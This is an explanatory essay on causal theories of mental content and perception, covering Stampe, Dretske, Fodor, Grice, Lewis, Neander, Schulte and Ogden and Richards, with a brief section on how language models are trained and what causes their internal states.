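# Causal theories of what mental states are about, and whether they apply to artificial systems

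## What it is for a state to be about something

A person who thinks that the dog next door needs a walk is thinking about a dog. The thought is presumably a state of that person's brain, yet it is about an animal on the other side of a wall. Causal theories of mental content try to explain this connection by cause and effect. On these theories, the thought is about dogs because of how dogs act, or have acted, on the thinker. Philosophers usually call the property of being about something intentionality, from a Latin word for being directed at something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* also gives a plainer word, aboutness. Intentionality in this sense has no special link with intending to do things, since beliefs, regrets, memories, words and pictures all have it.

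Current causal theories go back to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe, according to Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1981, Fred Dretske published a version that drew on the mathematical theory of information. Causal theories have competitors, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. *Mental Content* (Schulte, 2023) covers causal and informational theories together with teleological ones, which start from what a state is for, and structuralist ones, which rely on a structural similarity between a state and its object. It also covers the view that aboutness comes from conscious experience, and the view that crediting something with thoughts means adopting a useful strategy for predicting its behavior.

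### What any account has to explain

People can think about things that are absent or that never existed. A reader can love Anna Karenina, a fictional character, whereas Cleopatra could kiss Caesar only if both of them existed. This difference puzzled Franz Brentano, who began the modern discussion of intentionality in 1874. In a 1911 appendix, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he compared thinking with other relations. If one thing is larger than another or causes it, both exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. This is a particular problem for causal theories, because unicorns never existed and so cannot have caused anyone's thoughts about them. A dog that has left the room is less of a problem, since it affected the thinker earlier.

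A thought may also be wrong. Someone who sees a fox at dusk and takes it for a dog is in a state that represents a dog. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and it is possible only if what a state means can differ from what is present when it occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Millikan's theory of content rests partly on the stronger claim that nothing can represent an object unless it could also misrepresent it.

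A thought picks out one thing among the many that occur with it. Every animal with a kidney also has a heart, but thinking that an animal has a heart is not the same as thinking that it has a kidney. Similarly, a thought about a dog is about the dog rather than its outline, its visible surface or the light it reflects, although all of these are present whenever anyone sees a dog. Thoughts can also differ when they concern the same object. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two old names for Venus, and a person who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this against a purely causal account, since both thoughts trace back to the same planet.

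### Internal states and kinds of meaning

The word "belief" can refer to a state or to its content. Suppose Ava believes that Lionel Jospin, a former French prime minister, is a Socialist. "Her belief" may mean the physical state inside her that represents something, or it may mean what that state represents, namely that Jospin is a Socialist. The puzzle is how a state of Ava's brain can be about a man she may never have met. Causal theorists usually suppose that the state is something like the firing of a neuron or a group of neurons. Let D be whatever pattern of firing occurs in a person who thinks of a dog. The label is a neutral letter to avoid assuming what the pattern refers to. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, uses the example of horses to point out that a theory would be circular if it sorted such states by what they refer to before explaining how they come to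 refer.

Some things mean what they do because people have assigned them a meaning. For example, a red octagon at a junction means that drivers must stop, and "%" means percent. Philosophers often call such meaning derived; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives "assigned" as another term. Nobody seems to have assigned a meaning to D. Adams and Aizawa give reasons to doubt that thoughts borrow their content from public language. Thinking animals appear to have evolved before systems of communication did, and infants appear to represent things before they can speak. Causal theories therefore usually try to explain unassigned meaning and leave words for a separate analysis. Some philosophers reject this division. Daniel Dennett, for example, denies that there is a sharp line, because he thinks the supposedly original meaning of thoughts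 is itself a product of natural selection.

Smoke means fire, and nobody assigned that meaning either, but a thought does not mean something in the way that smoke does. Grice (1957) illustrates the difference with two examples in *Meaning*. Nobody can sensibly say that a patient's spots meant measles but that the patient did not have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but someone can sensibly add that the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice called meaning natural when "x means that p" entails p, as with the spots, and non-natural when it does not, as with the bell. The sentence "there is a fire" can be false, whereas smoke in a forest, given the usual background conditions, cannot.

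Thoughts can be false, so their meaning is non-natural, and no one assigned it to them. This combination makes thoughts hard to classify. No one assigned smoke or tree rings their meaning either, but what they mean cannot be false. The symbols of formal logic can express falsehoods, but people assign their meanings.

Natural meaning still attracts theorists as a starting point, partly because it shares a little of thought's selectivity. A compass carries information about the North Pole but not about where polar bears live, even if they live there, because no law ties the bears to the place. Natural meaning is less selective than thought when a law does connect two conditions. A galvanometer that indicates an electric current also indicates a difference in voltage, but a person can believe that a current is flowing without having any belief about voltage, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy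 points out.

### What a naturalistic account promises

Causal theorists hope to explain content in terms that do not already involve content. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave this requirement its standard form. The theorist must find a true statement of the type "R represents S if and only if C", where R is the representation, S is a state of affairs and C is a condition stated without intentional or semantic expressions, such as "means", "refers", "about", "believes" or "intends". Fodor set this requirement because he worried that meaning might never find a place in the natural order. If C mentions only physical conditions, a purely physical system can satisfy it. Adams and Aizawa conclude that anyone who wanted to build a robot that really thinks would have to design it so that some of its internal parts had content because they met such conditions.

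Grice's own account of non-natural meaning does not meet the requirement. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognize that intention. Intentions are themselves about things, so the account explains what utterances mean by assuming that mental states are already about things.

Grice also considered and rejected a causal account, taken largely from the philosopher C. L. Stevenson, on which a sign has meaning if it tends to arise from an attitude in a speaker and to produce an attitude in an audience. Grice replied that people tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers conclude that they are going to one, yet putting on the coat does not mean, in the non-natural sense, that the wearer is going to a dance. He was writing about communication, so the objection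 does not apply directly to theories of thought. It does show that regular causal links are common and that few of them amount to the kind of meaning that can be false.

Keeping the forbidden words out of C may be too easy. In the chapter *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins takes an actual occasion on which a cat caused a "cat" thought, calls the mechanism responsible M, and says that a cat would cause such a thought if M operated on it in similar circumstances. This condition contains no semantic words, but on the computational theory of mind that Fodor accepts, M works by drawing inferences from stored knowledge, so it can work only if the system already represents things. Fodor had presented his rule as a minimum. If Cummins is right, a good C must also make clear why a state that satisfies it represents anything.

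Philosophers also disagree about how to choose between theories that follow the rule. An influential proposal is to compare the contents each theory assigns with the contents that appear in the best scientific explanations. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) raises difficulties for two common versions of that comparison.

### The crude causal account and four causes that break it

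Causal theories handle two problems better than the older idea that thoughts represent their objects by resembling them. First, a picture of Gandhi resembles everyone who looks like Gandhi, but a thought about Gandhi is not about his doubles. Second, resemblance runs in both directions, so a dog resembles its portrait, but the dog does not represent the portrait. Stampe gave the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it, even though it looks just as much like Trudy. Fodor made the same point with tigers. If one tiger left a set of prints, another tiger did not, however alike the two may be.

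The simplest theory to build on this, which Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a state means whatever causes it. According to *Covariance II*, a single occurrence of a mental symbol denotes its cause, and the symbol as a type expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. D would then mean "dog" because dogs cause D. But other things also cause D. Adams and Aizawa sort them into four groups, and a causal theory needs a principled way to exclude them all from D's content.

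The most familiar errors involve look-alikes. A fox in poor light can cause D, the state that should mean "dog", and so can a wolf or a papier-mâché dog. A person who takes a fox for a dog seems to have made a mistake. But on the crude account, D means whatever causes it, so D means "dog or fox" and there was no mistake. Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Requiring D's meaning to be what reliably causes it does not solve the problem, because some errors are systematic. If a person regularly takes shrews for mice, then shrews reliably cause the state that should mean "mouse".

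Interference with the brain, such as a dose of LSD, a tumour or an electrode in the right place, can also cause D. An electrode causes D as surely as a dog does, even though it does not look like a dog and better lighting would not prevent the effect. Yet nobody supposes that D means "dog or electrode".

Hearing the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" will also make a person think of a dog, even if no dog is nearby. Unlike the person who sees the fox, this person has made no error. Adams and Aizawa observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the problem of which causes count can therefore arise without a false belief. Such cases are probably not rare. Rupert allows that horses may cause only 5% of his "horse" thoughts, and he expects most of the others to come from reasoning or from other people mentioning horses.

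The crude account also faces what philosophers call the distality problem. A dog causes D through a series of intermediate steps, each of which is also a cause of D. Light from the dog forms a pattern on the retina, the pattern sets off signals in the optic nerve, and further steps in the brain lead to D. In hearing, the chain runs through the air, the eardrum and the small bones of the ear. A fox causes D only occasionally, but a retinal pattern is present whenever someone sees a dog, so the crude account gives at least as much reason to say that D means the pattern as that it means the dog.

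Adams and Aizawa admit that the grouping is a simplification, since critics in the original literature bring different cases against different theories, but it gives the theories a common test. A theory can't exclude the fox, the electrode, the question and the retina by saying that D is not about them, because "about" is one of the words that C may not contain. Adams and Aizawa find less obvious forms of the same weakness in many of the serious attempts, where the clause that separates the right causes from the wrong ones may reintroduce a semantic notion.

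### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own, called its activation. A pattern of activations that occurs while the network processes an input is the nearest counterpart of D. The weights start out random and are adjusted by training. The network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far that output is from the desired one and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats this on a very large number of examples. In a language model, the input is text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that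 did come next in the original text, which in most cases a person wrote. Developers usually then train the model on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers and problems whose answers a program can check. Many current models also take in images, but a model that takes in only text never receives light from a dog. When a passage mentions dogs, words are the immediate cause of whatever pattern of activations occurs in the model. Its only kind of input is therefore talk, which is just one of several causes of D in a human thinker.

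## Awareness as an effect of its object

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Stampe's photograph would still be of Judy and not of her twin even if it looked nothing like her, because Judy helped to produce it. Causal theorists think seeing works similarly. When someone looks at Judy, light from her face changes something in the viewer's eyes and brain, and on a causal theory the viewer sees her at least partly because she has this effect. A stronger version holds that awareness of a thing is nothing more than an effect of that thing.

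Anyone who defends either version has to say which causes count. The flash, the lens and the photographer's finger also helped produce Judy's photograph, but it is not a photograph of any of them.

### Grice's clock, pillar and torches

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, began with H. H. Price's formula that a person perceives an object if and only if the object causes the person to have a sense-datum, a private item of experience such as a patch of red. Grice preferred to speak only of how things look to someone, as in "It looks to X as if there is a clock on the shelf." He then asked whether X can see the clock if the clock does not help to cause this impression.

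Suppose an expert stimulates X's brain so that it looks to X as if there is a clock on the shelf. A real clock happens to be there in plain view, but X's impression would stay the same if someone took it away. Grice thought that X does not see the clock. Similarly, suppose a person seems to see a pillar straight ahead, and there really is one there. But a mirror stands in front of it and reflects a different pillar that looks just like it. The person sees the reflected pillar, not the one behind the mirror. Grice explained that the clock and the hidden pillar play no part in causing the impressions.

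However, a causal contribution is not enough for seeing. When X looks at a clock in daylight, the sun and X's own eyes help cause X's visual impression, but X does not see them. Price tried to exclude them on the grounds that a change in the sun or the eyes would alter all of X's visual impressions, while a change in the clock would alter only some. Grice replied with a case in which several torches each light a different object on a dark night. Tampering with one torch changes how only one object looks, so by Price's test X sees that torch, even if it is hidden from view.

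Grice concluded that the object must cause the impression in the right way, and he proposed to indicate that way by examples. When a person looks at their hand in good light, for instance, the hand causes it to look to them as if a hand were there. A person sees an object if it contributes to their impression in that kind of way. Grice left the details as a "blank space" for specialists to fill in. He kept light waves and retinas out of the definition because people who have never heard of them still know what seeing is.

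He set no limit on how far an object's appearance may differ from the object, because people wearing distorting spectacles still see things they cannot recognize. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* criticizes this view because it would count experiencing a mere flash or blur as seeing the thing that caused it, even if the viewer could not make out any object.

Grice's argument also relies on readers agreeing with him about the cases. In *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception*, Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke put similar cases to people without philosophical training and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 10, that they would see the object. The average was 9.4 for a tomato in plain view, 2.1 for a pillar behind a mirror, and 2.4 for a dog in front of someone wearing a virtual reality headset. But for a clock in front of someone whose brain a scientist is stimulating, it was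 4.4, and 15% of participants chose 10. These figures come from 68 participants, nearly all students, and deserve some caution because the researchers excluded another 65 for misunderstanding at least one case. Roberts and colleagues concluded that the answers strongly support only the claim that nothing may block the view. This is a problem for philosophers who think the causal condition is part of the ordinary concept of seeing. It matters less to a theory of aboutness, which could be a discovery about seeing that few people would have guessed.

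### Lewis on the wrong routes

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) described cases in which an object causes an accurate experience but the person does not see the object. In one, a wizard casts a spell that makes the person in front of him hallucinate at random, and by luck the person hallucinates a wizard casting a spell. Philosophers call such a route from cause to effect a deviant causal chain, and Lewis called the result a veridical hallucination, meaning one that happens to be correct.

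Lewis first had to explain what makes an experience match a scene, since nothing in the brain looks like a landscape. Roughly, he took the content of an experience to be whatever nearly anyone who had it would come to believe. Holmes would conclude more from a given experience than Watson, so only the beliefs they would share belong to its content. The experience matches the scene to the extent that this content is correct. Lewis's account of seeing therefore assumes that beliefs already have content. Fodor's rule forbids that assumption in a theory of content, but a theorist who follows the rule could still use Lewis's way of separating good causal routes from bad ones.

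Following Grice, one might exclude the wizard's spell because it is not the usual process. Lewis objected that unusual processes can also allow someone to see. He imagined a prosthetic eye in which a small television camera sends signals to a computer, which stimulates a blind person's brain through electrodes and produces experiences that match the scene. Lewis thought that this person sees. He argued that we know which processes to count as close enough to the usual one only because we already know which of them allow someone to see. A process also need not work often. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might work only once, and its owner would see on that occasion.

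What matters, according to Lewis, is what would have happened if the scene had been different. He required a large class of possible scenes, divided into many groups that do not overlap, such that:

1. any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it;
2. any two scenes from different groups would cause different experiences.

The second condition rules out seeing in total darkness. Every pitch-dark scene would cause a matching experience, but it would be the same experience each time, and Lewis regarded seeing as a capacity to tell scenes apart. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, since the class can vary in size, the groups in number and the match in closeness, so some people with partial blindness will be borderline cases.

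Lewis's light meter case is a good test of his conditions. A blind man has electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a green valley whenever they are on. A meter on his head turns them on if the average brightness in front of him passes a threshold. He happens to be facing such a valley on a bright day, so the valley causes his experience and the experience matches it. If he were facing an equally bright car park, the electrodes would stay on and he would still have the experience of a valley, so the first condition fails for nearly every bright scene. A man with a working prosthetic eye would have the experience of a car park. Lewis's conditions give the right answer in both cases without any mention of retinas or light waves.

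Accounts that require experience to depend on the scene do less well if someone stands ready to interfere. Lewis imagined a censor who wants me to have exactly the experience I am having now. My eyes work normally and the scene causes my experience, so the censor does nothing. If the scene had been different, the censor would have given me the same experience by other means. My experience therefore does not depend on the scene, and Lewis accepted the consequence that I do not see. *Censored Vision* (Le Catt 1982), which Lewis published under a pseudonym, argues that I do see.

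Le Catt proposed tracing the dependence one step at a time. The signal in my optic nerve depends on the scene, since a different scene would have produced a different signal before the censor could intervene. My experience in turn depends on the signal. If only the signal had been different, the censor would already have checked the scene, found it satisfactory and stayed idle, so I would have had a different experience. Each step depends on the one before, and Le Catt thought this was enough for seeing, even though my experience does not depend on the scene. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* argues for a larger change, in which the causal condition concerns what produces an experience rather than what makes a difference to it. The censor then seems irrelevant, because it produces nothing.

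Lewis's conditions also don't settle whether the viewer sees Judy or Trudy. If Trudy had been standing in Judy's place, the viewer would have had the same experience, and it would have matched just as well. Lewis knew this, and set out to explain only what it is to see, not what it is to see a particular thing. To explain why the viewer sees Judy, a causal theorist still has to say that Judy actually caused the experience.

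### Direct apprehension in Ogden and Richards

C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards had defended the bolder version of the idea decades earlier. In "Signs in Perception", a chapter of *The Meaning of Meaning*, first published in 1923, they wrote that "to be directly apprehended is to cause certain happenings in the nerves". They took this to mean that a person directly apprehends a change in a sense organ, and that apprehending it is a further change in the nervous system. On this view, someone who looks at a table directly apprehends only a change in the eye, and apprehends the table indirectly, by interpreting that change as a sign of it.

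Ogden and Richards supported this with the example of a coin. A florin lying on the palm of an outstretched hand looks elliptical, but from directly above it looks round. The coin cannot be both, and it has not changed. They concluded that the surface of the coin is not given directly in either case, and that people work out its real shape from signs. Their main argument was that every rival account has to add a relation of "immediate knowing" that nobody can explain, while theirs needs only causes and effects in the body.

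They considered the objection that a patch of color seems nothing like a change in the retina. They answered that passing through a station on an express train is not much like what the station-master sees, although it is the same event. The comparison shows that one event can seem very different from two positions, but not that the patch of color and the change in the retina are one event.

The definition itself has a more serious problem. The table and the light it reflects also cause happenings in the nerves. If causing such happenings is enough, the person directly apprehends the table as well, and Ogden and Richards have given no reason to limit direct apprehension to what happens in the eye.

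### From the dog to the nerve firing

Causal theorists who hold that thoughts can be about dogs face the reverse difficulty, known as the distality problem. Reflected light, a retinal pattern and signals in the optic nerve all come between a dog and D, the neural firing that occurs when a person thinks of a dog. These theorists must explain why D is about the dog and not about one of these nearer causes.

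The conditions that Grice and Lewis proposed do not solve this problem. The retinal pattern contributes to D just as the dog does. D also depends on the retinal pattern as Lewis required, since different patterns would have led to different firing. Lewis avoided the problem only because his conditions mention "the scene before the eyes", and the retina is not part of that scene. This is reasonable in an account of seeing, where everyone agrees that people see what is in front of them, but a theory of content has to explain why the distant object is what D is about. Requiring good light and a clear view does not help either, because the retinal pattern is still present under those conditions.

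To choose among a state's causes, some philosophers propose that the state represents whatever has the strongest statistical tie to it. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, grant that this is better than counting every condition a state makes more likely as something the state represents. Activity in retinal cells makes it more likely that light is striking them, but also that the sun is out, the person is awake and the shops are open. Looking for the strongest tie reduces this list to one item, but Artiga and Sebastián argue that it will be the wrong one, because the strongest tie is to something near the state and not to the distant object.

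A short calculation supports them. Suppose that a dog can affect D only by way of the retina, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the retinal patterns that a dog can produce. Then

P(D | dog) = P(D | r₁) × P(r₁ | dog) + P(D | r₂) × P(r₂ | dog) + …

The probability of D given a dog is thus an average of the probabilities of D given each pattern, weighted by how often dogs produce that pattern, so it cannot be higher than the highest of them. For example, if a side view sets off D 95% of the time, a rear view 65% of the time, and the two are equally common, then dogs set off D 80% of the time, and D is tied more strongly to the side-view pattern than to dogs. Rupert's theory may avoid this result, because it applies only to natural kinds, and a pattern on the retina is probably not one.

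Artiga and Sebastián suggest that theories of this type also need the notion of a function, which is roughly what a mechanism is for. But functions alone do not solve the problem. Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the mechanism behind it has the function of responding to. Her main example is the toad, which has midbrain cells, called T5(2) cells, that fire when a worm goes by. The toad then tries to catch the worm. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Neander's admission that the toad's visual system responds to the worm by responding to light. If evolution favored the system for doing one by doing the other, it favored the system for doing both. The firing would then represent the light as well as the worm.

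Neander's solution was to compare the links by the information they carry. When one link carries information about another but not the reverse, Neander takes the second to be the content. A worm-shaped pattern on the toad's retina carries information about a worm, but the worm carries none about the retina, since it might be under a leaf where no toad can see it. This favors the worm over everything between the worm and the firing.

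Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argued that Neander's theory still faces the problem. In his example, which Garson describes in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads snap only at the red insects because they need potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium, so Neander's rule allows the toad's state to represent potassium. Neander did not want this result, because she thinks such states represent features of an object's surface. On her view, T5(2) firing represents something small and elongated moving in the direction of its length. But the potassium is inside the insect and no further along the causal chain than the insect's color. Garson therefore regards this as a separate problem about which property of an object a state represents. If he is right, the example does not show that Neander's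 rule picks the wrong link in the chain between the animal and its prey.

### The answer from perceptual constancy

Schulte proposed a different solution, based on the fact that people and animals can respond to an object in the same way even when its effects on their senses vary a great deal. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. For example, a white sheet of paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room, although far more light reaches the eye in sunlight. Toads have perceptual constancy for size. An object one centimeter high makes an image of 2° on the toad's retina from about 29 centimeters away and 32° from about 1.7 centimeters away (distances calculated by trigonometry), and the T5(2) cells fire in both cases.

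Schulte argues that the retinal patterns present when the T5(2) cells fire in normal circumstances vary, but that a small moving object produces them each time. That object is therefore the only thing the system has the function of responding to with T5(2) firing, and Schulte concludes that perception represents the distant object. Ogden and Richards had used the same kind of variation, in the appearance of a coin, to argue that people do not directly apprehend the coin.

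Dretske had already discussed constancy in 1981. In 1986 he generalized the argument to include effects of an object on different senses. A kangaroo rat, for example, might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. If either leads to the same internal state, that state is no more about the image than about the noise, and the snake is the natural candidate for what it is about. Dretske accepted that the argument does not cover some organisms. A bacterium that finds north with a single internal magnet has only one way of detecting it, and he thought there was no principled way to say what its state is about.

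A critic can reply that the various retinal patterns do have something in common, since each belongs to the list "pattern one or pattern two or pattern three" and so on. Something on the list is present every time the state occurs, so the critic can ask why the state isn't about the list. This is the disjunction problem again, with retinal patterns in place of foxes. Schulte answered that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one. The insect's redness and its potassium are equally natural, so he chose the more immediate cause, the redness. Garson accepts that the naturalness rule gives the right answer, but calls it ad hoc because nothing else in the theory leads to it.

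He prefers Dretske's reply, which relies on learning. A rat that can also learn to recognize snakes by smell has no fixed list of patterns, since it may add new ones at any time, while the snake stays the same. This is a better reason than a rule against lists, but it covers only animals that can learn new cues. If a toad's cues are fixed for life, its list is complete and the reply doesn't answer the critic's question.

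Balthazar objects that Schulte's solution, as Balthazar reads it, works only if a species' ancestors actually encountered varied patterns at the eye. Suppose a species has the machinery for constancy but has always lived in light so uniform that a given distant color always produced the same pattern. The pattern was then present, just as the color was, on every occasion that mattered for natural selection, and the machinery made no difference. Balthazar regards this as a minor objection that Schulte could probably answer.

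Balthazar's main objection concerns color in varied light. In a simple model, the light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product of the light falling on the surface, the share the surface reflects and the share of that reflected light that gets through to the eye. In clear air, a white surface that reflects 80% of 100 units of light and a gray one that reflects 40% of 200 units both send 80 units towards the eye. The visual system has to infer the surface's color from this product, which alone does not determine it. Balthazar argues from the details of how visual systems handle this problem that some condition at the eye is present in all the normal cases after all. If he is right, constancy fails to single out the distant color, though the toad's response to size might still escape the objection.

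## Signs as carriers of past co-occurrences

Ogden and Richards held that someone who looks at a table gets from a change in the eye to the table by treating the change as a sign. In the third chapter of *The Meaning of Meaning*, they explained what treating something as a sign involves in purely causal terms, as they had with direct apprehension. A sign works because it once occurred together with other things, and the thought it prompts is about whatever would complete the same pattern this time. A thought can therefore be about something that has not happened yet, because its object depends on what used to accompany the sign and not, as in the crude causal account, on what caused the thought.

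### Engrams and mnemic causation

They took the word "engram" from Richard Semon, a German zoologist who published books on memory in 1904 and 1909. An engram is the lasting trace that a stimulus leaves in an organism. Semon thought that everything a person senses at one time leaves a single trace. Pincock (2007), in *Richard Semon and Russell's Analysis of Mind*, gives the example of someone who wakes in the dark to the buzz of an alarm clock and the smell of coffee. The buzz, the smell and the darkness leave one engram, and if any of them recurs, the person tends to recall all three. A hundred such mornings leave a hundred engrams. The buzz then revives them all, which was Semon's explanation of why repetition makes a memory more vivid.

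According to Semon, a sensation persists for a short time after its cause has gone, growing fainter. When someone strikes a match, the sensation of the scrape would still be faintly present when the flame appears, so one engram could contain both even though the scrape comes first.

Bertrand Russell read Semon in 1919. Pincock found from letters that the psychologist Adolf Wohlgemuth had heard Russell lecture on memory and lent him both books. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell wrote of "mnemic causation", in which past events help to cause a present one. For example, a child who has burnt a hand draws back from a fire that another child reaches for. Semon would have explained the difference by a trace the burn left in the first child's body. Nobody had observed such traces, so Russell preferred to count the burn itself as part of the cause, though he thought mnemic causation probably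 depends ultimately on ordinary physical causes in the nerves.

Ogden and Richards did not need to settle whether engrams exist. A reader who doubted that they do could suppose merely that a sign produces an excitation like the one the original stimulus produced. McElvenny (2014), in *Ogden and Richards' The Meaning of Meaning and early analytic philosophy*, points out that they kept an ironic distance from Semon's vocabulary. They remarked that its novelty had drawn attention to facts people had thought too familiar to matter.

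### The caterpillar, the gong and the match

Their simplest case comes from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. One of his chickens seized a caterpillar with yellow and black stripes, rejected it because it tasted bad, and left such caterpillars alone from then on. The first encounter had consisted of a sight, a seizing and a taste. Later, the sight alone affected the chicken much as the whole encounter had, or at least enough to stop it from seizing another one. The chicken may or may not have had an image of the taste.

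Ogden and Richards regarded this as typical of all interpretation. They defined a sign as a stimulus that resembles part of an earlier stimulus and is enough to call up the engram that the earlier stimulus left. They admitted that people disagree about how close the resemblance has to be.

Ogden and Richards's second case is a dog that runs to the dining room when it hears the dinner gong, even from parts of the house where it cannot smell the food. In the past, the gong, the smell, the sight of people eating and some scraps for the dog have occurred together. They called a recurring group of events like this an external context. A psychological context, in this case, consists of the dog's present hearing of the gong, its past hearings of similar sounds, the smells that went with them and the process that now sends it to the dining room. These events may be years apart, so the context can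 connect today's gong with dinners long past. On their view, a process in the dog is an interpretation simply because it has the right place in a psychological context, and no separate act of understanding is required.

One definition covers both kinds of context. A context is a group of things or events that have certain characters and stand in a certain relation, such that other groups with the same characters and relation occur "nearly uniformly". In the third case, the struck match, the characters are being a scrape and being a flame. The relation includes closeness in time and space, since a scrape in America and a flame in China do not form a context.

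A context also has a direction. Ogden and Richards called a context determinative in respect of the flame if a scrape makes it probable that a flame will follow, and determinative in respect of the scrape if a flame makes it probable that a scrape came before it. The same context may be determinative in respect of both.

### How a thought can be "caused by" a future flame

A person who hears a match scrape expects a flame, but the flame has not appeared yet, so it cannot have caused the expectation. Ogden and Richards nevertheless claimed that "I am thinking of A" is the same thing as "My thought is being caused by A", and they expected this to "shock every right-minded person". They attributed the shock to imagining that a cause forces its effect to happen. In their view, a scientific account requires only that events recur in more or less uniform contexts, and "caused by" has to be expanded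 in those terms.

On this account, saying that a thought is directed to flame amounts to saying that it resembles, in certain respects, thoughts that flames have caused. Past flames acted on the thinker, and the present scrape has called up a process like the ones they produced. This definition doesn't use words such as "about" or "means", so Ogden and Richards at least tried to meet the requirement that Fodor set some sixty years later.

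An appendix to *The Meaning of Meaning* sets the theory out for the simplest case, in which the sign and the referent are both sensations. Let s be the sound of the present scrape and i the process that follows it in the hearer. In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

1. In the past, the hearer had pairs of sensations, (s₁, f₁), (s₂, f₂) and so on, in which each s was a harsh scraping sound, each f was a flaring sensation and the two were close together. Such pairs form a context, so a scraping sound makes a flaring sensation probable.
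2. The past pairs together with s and i form a psychological context, in which the other members make a process of i's kind probable.
3. In that case i is an interpretation of s. It is the belief that something flaring will occur close to s.
4. If there is a flaring sensation f that stands to s as the earlier ones stood to the earlier scrapes, then f is the referent of i, and i is true. If there is none, i is false.

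The flame makes the expectation true just by completing the context that the scrape began, and does not have to affect the expectation itself. Ogden and Richards added that explaining what a belief refers to already explains what makes it true, so no further question remains about how the belief corresponds to the facts.

### Two hundred matches

Suppose a person has struck 200 matches and 180 of them lit. A flame followed the scrape 90% of the time, so the context is determinative in respect of the flame if 90% counts as probable. It need not be determinative in respect of the scrape. If the same person has seen 600 flames, most of them on candles and gas rings, then only 180 of them, or 30%, followed a scrape, and a flame is a poor sign that someone has struck a match.

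The person now strikes match number 201. If it lights, the referent of the expectation is that flame, not any of the 180 earlier ones, even though they explain why the person expects a flame.

If the match is damp and nothing happens, no event completes the context and the expectation is false. The person had good reason to expect a flame, but Ogden and Richards noted that this does not guarantee one. They distinguished falsity from misinterpretation, which happens when something interferes with the psychological context, typically when people are tired or asleep. The person with the damp match has interpreted the sound correctly but still believes something false. Ogden and Richards mentioned blood pressure as one physical cause of baseless convictions. An electrode that makes someone think of a dog would presumably be another.

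A flame from another source is a harder case for the definition. Suppose the damp match fails to light, but a bystander flicks a lighter nearby at that moment. The appendix names no relation except closeness, and if closeness is enough, the lighter's flame is the referent and the expectation was true. Yet most people would say that the person expected the match to light and was wrong. Ogden and Richards could require a tighter relation, such as the flame being on the head of the match. But the 180 earlier flames were both close to the scrape and on the match, so the person's history fits either relation, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

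Ogden and Richards discussed a related puzzle. A man believes that there will be a flame and that he is in a powder factory, and these two beliefs together are signs that lead him to a third, that the end is at hand. Suppose one of the first two is false, but the room blows up from some other cause. They replied that the man's third belief is false, although his words might produce a true belief in a hearer. This follows from their rule that the explosion has to complete a context along with the referents of the first two beliefs, because the false one has no referent. The result is hard to accept, because it means that a man who thinks he is about to die in an explosion, and then does, was mistaken. People ordinarily separate how someone came to believe a thing from what would make the belief true, and the theory makes the second depend on the first.

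### False beliefs and general beliefs

A false expectation of a flame and a false expectation of a noise are plainly different beliefs, but neither has a referent in the sense of step 4. E. B. Holt had earlier proposed a causal theory on which the content of a boy's thought when he goes fishing is the fish in the pond. Ogden and Richards objected that this theory does not cover a boy who is wrong about the pond.

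Ogden and Richards's own answer was that a false belief is a compound of simpler references that are each true. Suppose someone says "This is a book" about a box. According to *The Meaning of Meaning*, the belief contains references to any book, to anything that exists now and to anything that is here. Each succeeds, since there are books and there is something here now. When such a belief is true, the three references together pick out a single object that is a book, here and now. No object fits all three in this case, so the whole belief is false. Ogden and Richards took its referent to be the set of the scattered referents of its parts.

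A more elaborate case is a golfer who exclaims "Nicely over!" while the ball is still on the ground. The golfer's thought refers to a stroke, a flying piece of turf, a bunker and a ball, which are all real, but it combines them in a way that does not match the facts. We need not suppose that the thought is about a flight of the ball that never occurred. In their next chapter, Ogden and Richards say that true reference is to things as they are actually arranged, and false reference is to the same things in some other arrangement.

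On this account, someone who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk is referring to dogs, to something over there and to the present moment, and combining them wrongly. Unlike the crude account, this allows the belief to be mistaken. But it works only if the part of the belief that refers to dogs does not also refer to foxes.

The theory implies that the simplest references cannot fail. The word "green" brings green to mind because people have often heard it in the presence of green things. The belief that there are green things must then be true, since the word could not have gained this effect without them. Mistakes, and ideas of things that do not exist, such as a phoenix, can therefore arise only from combining simple references.

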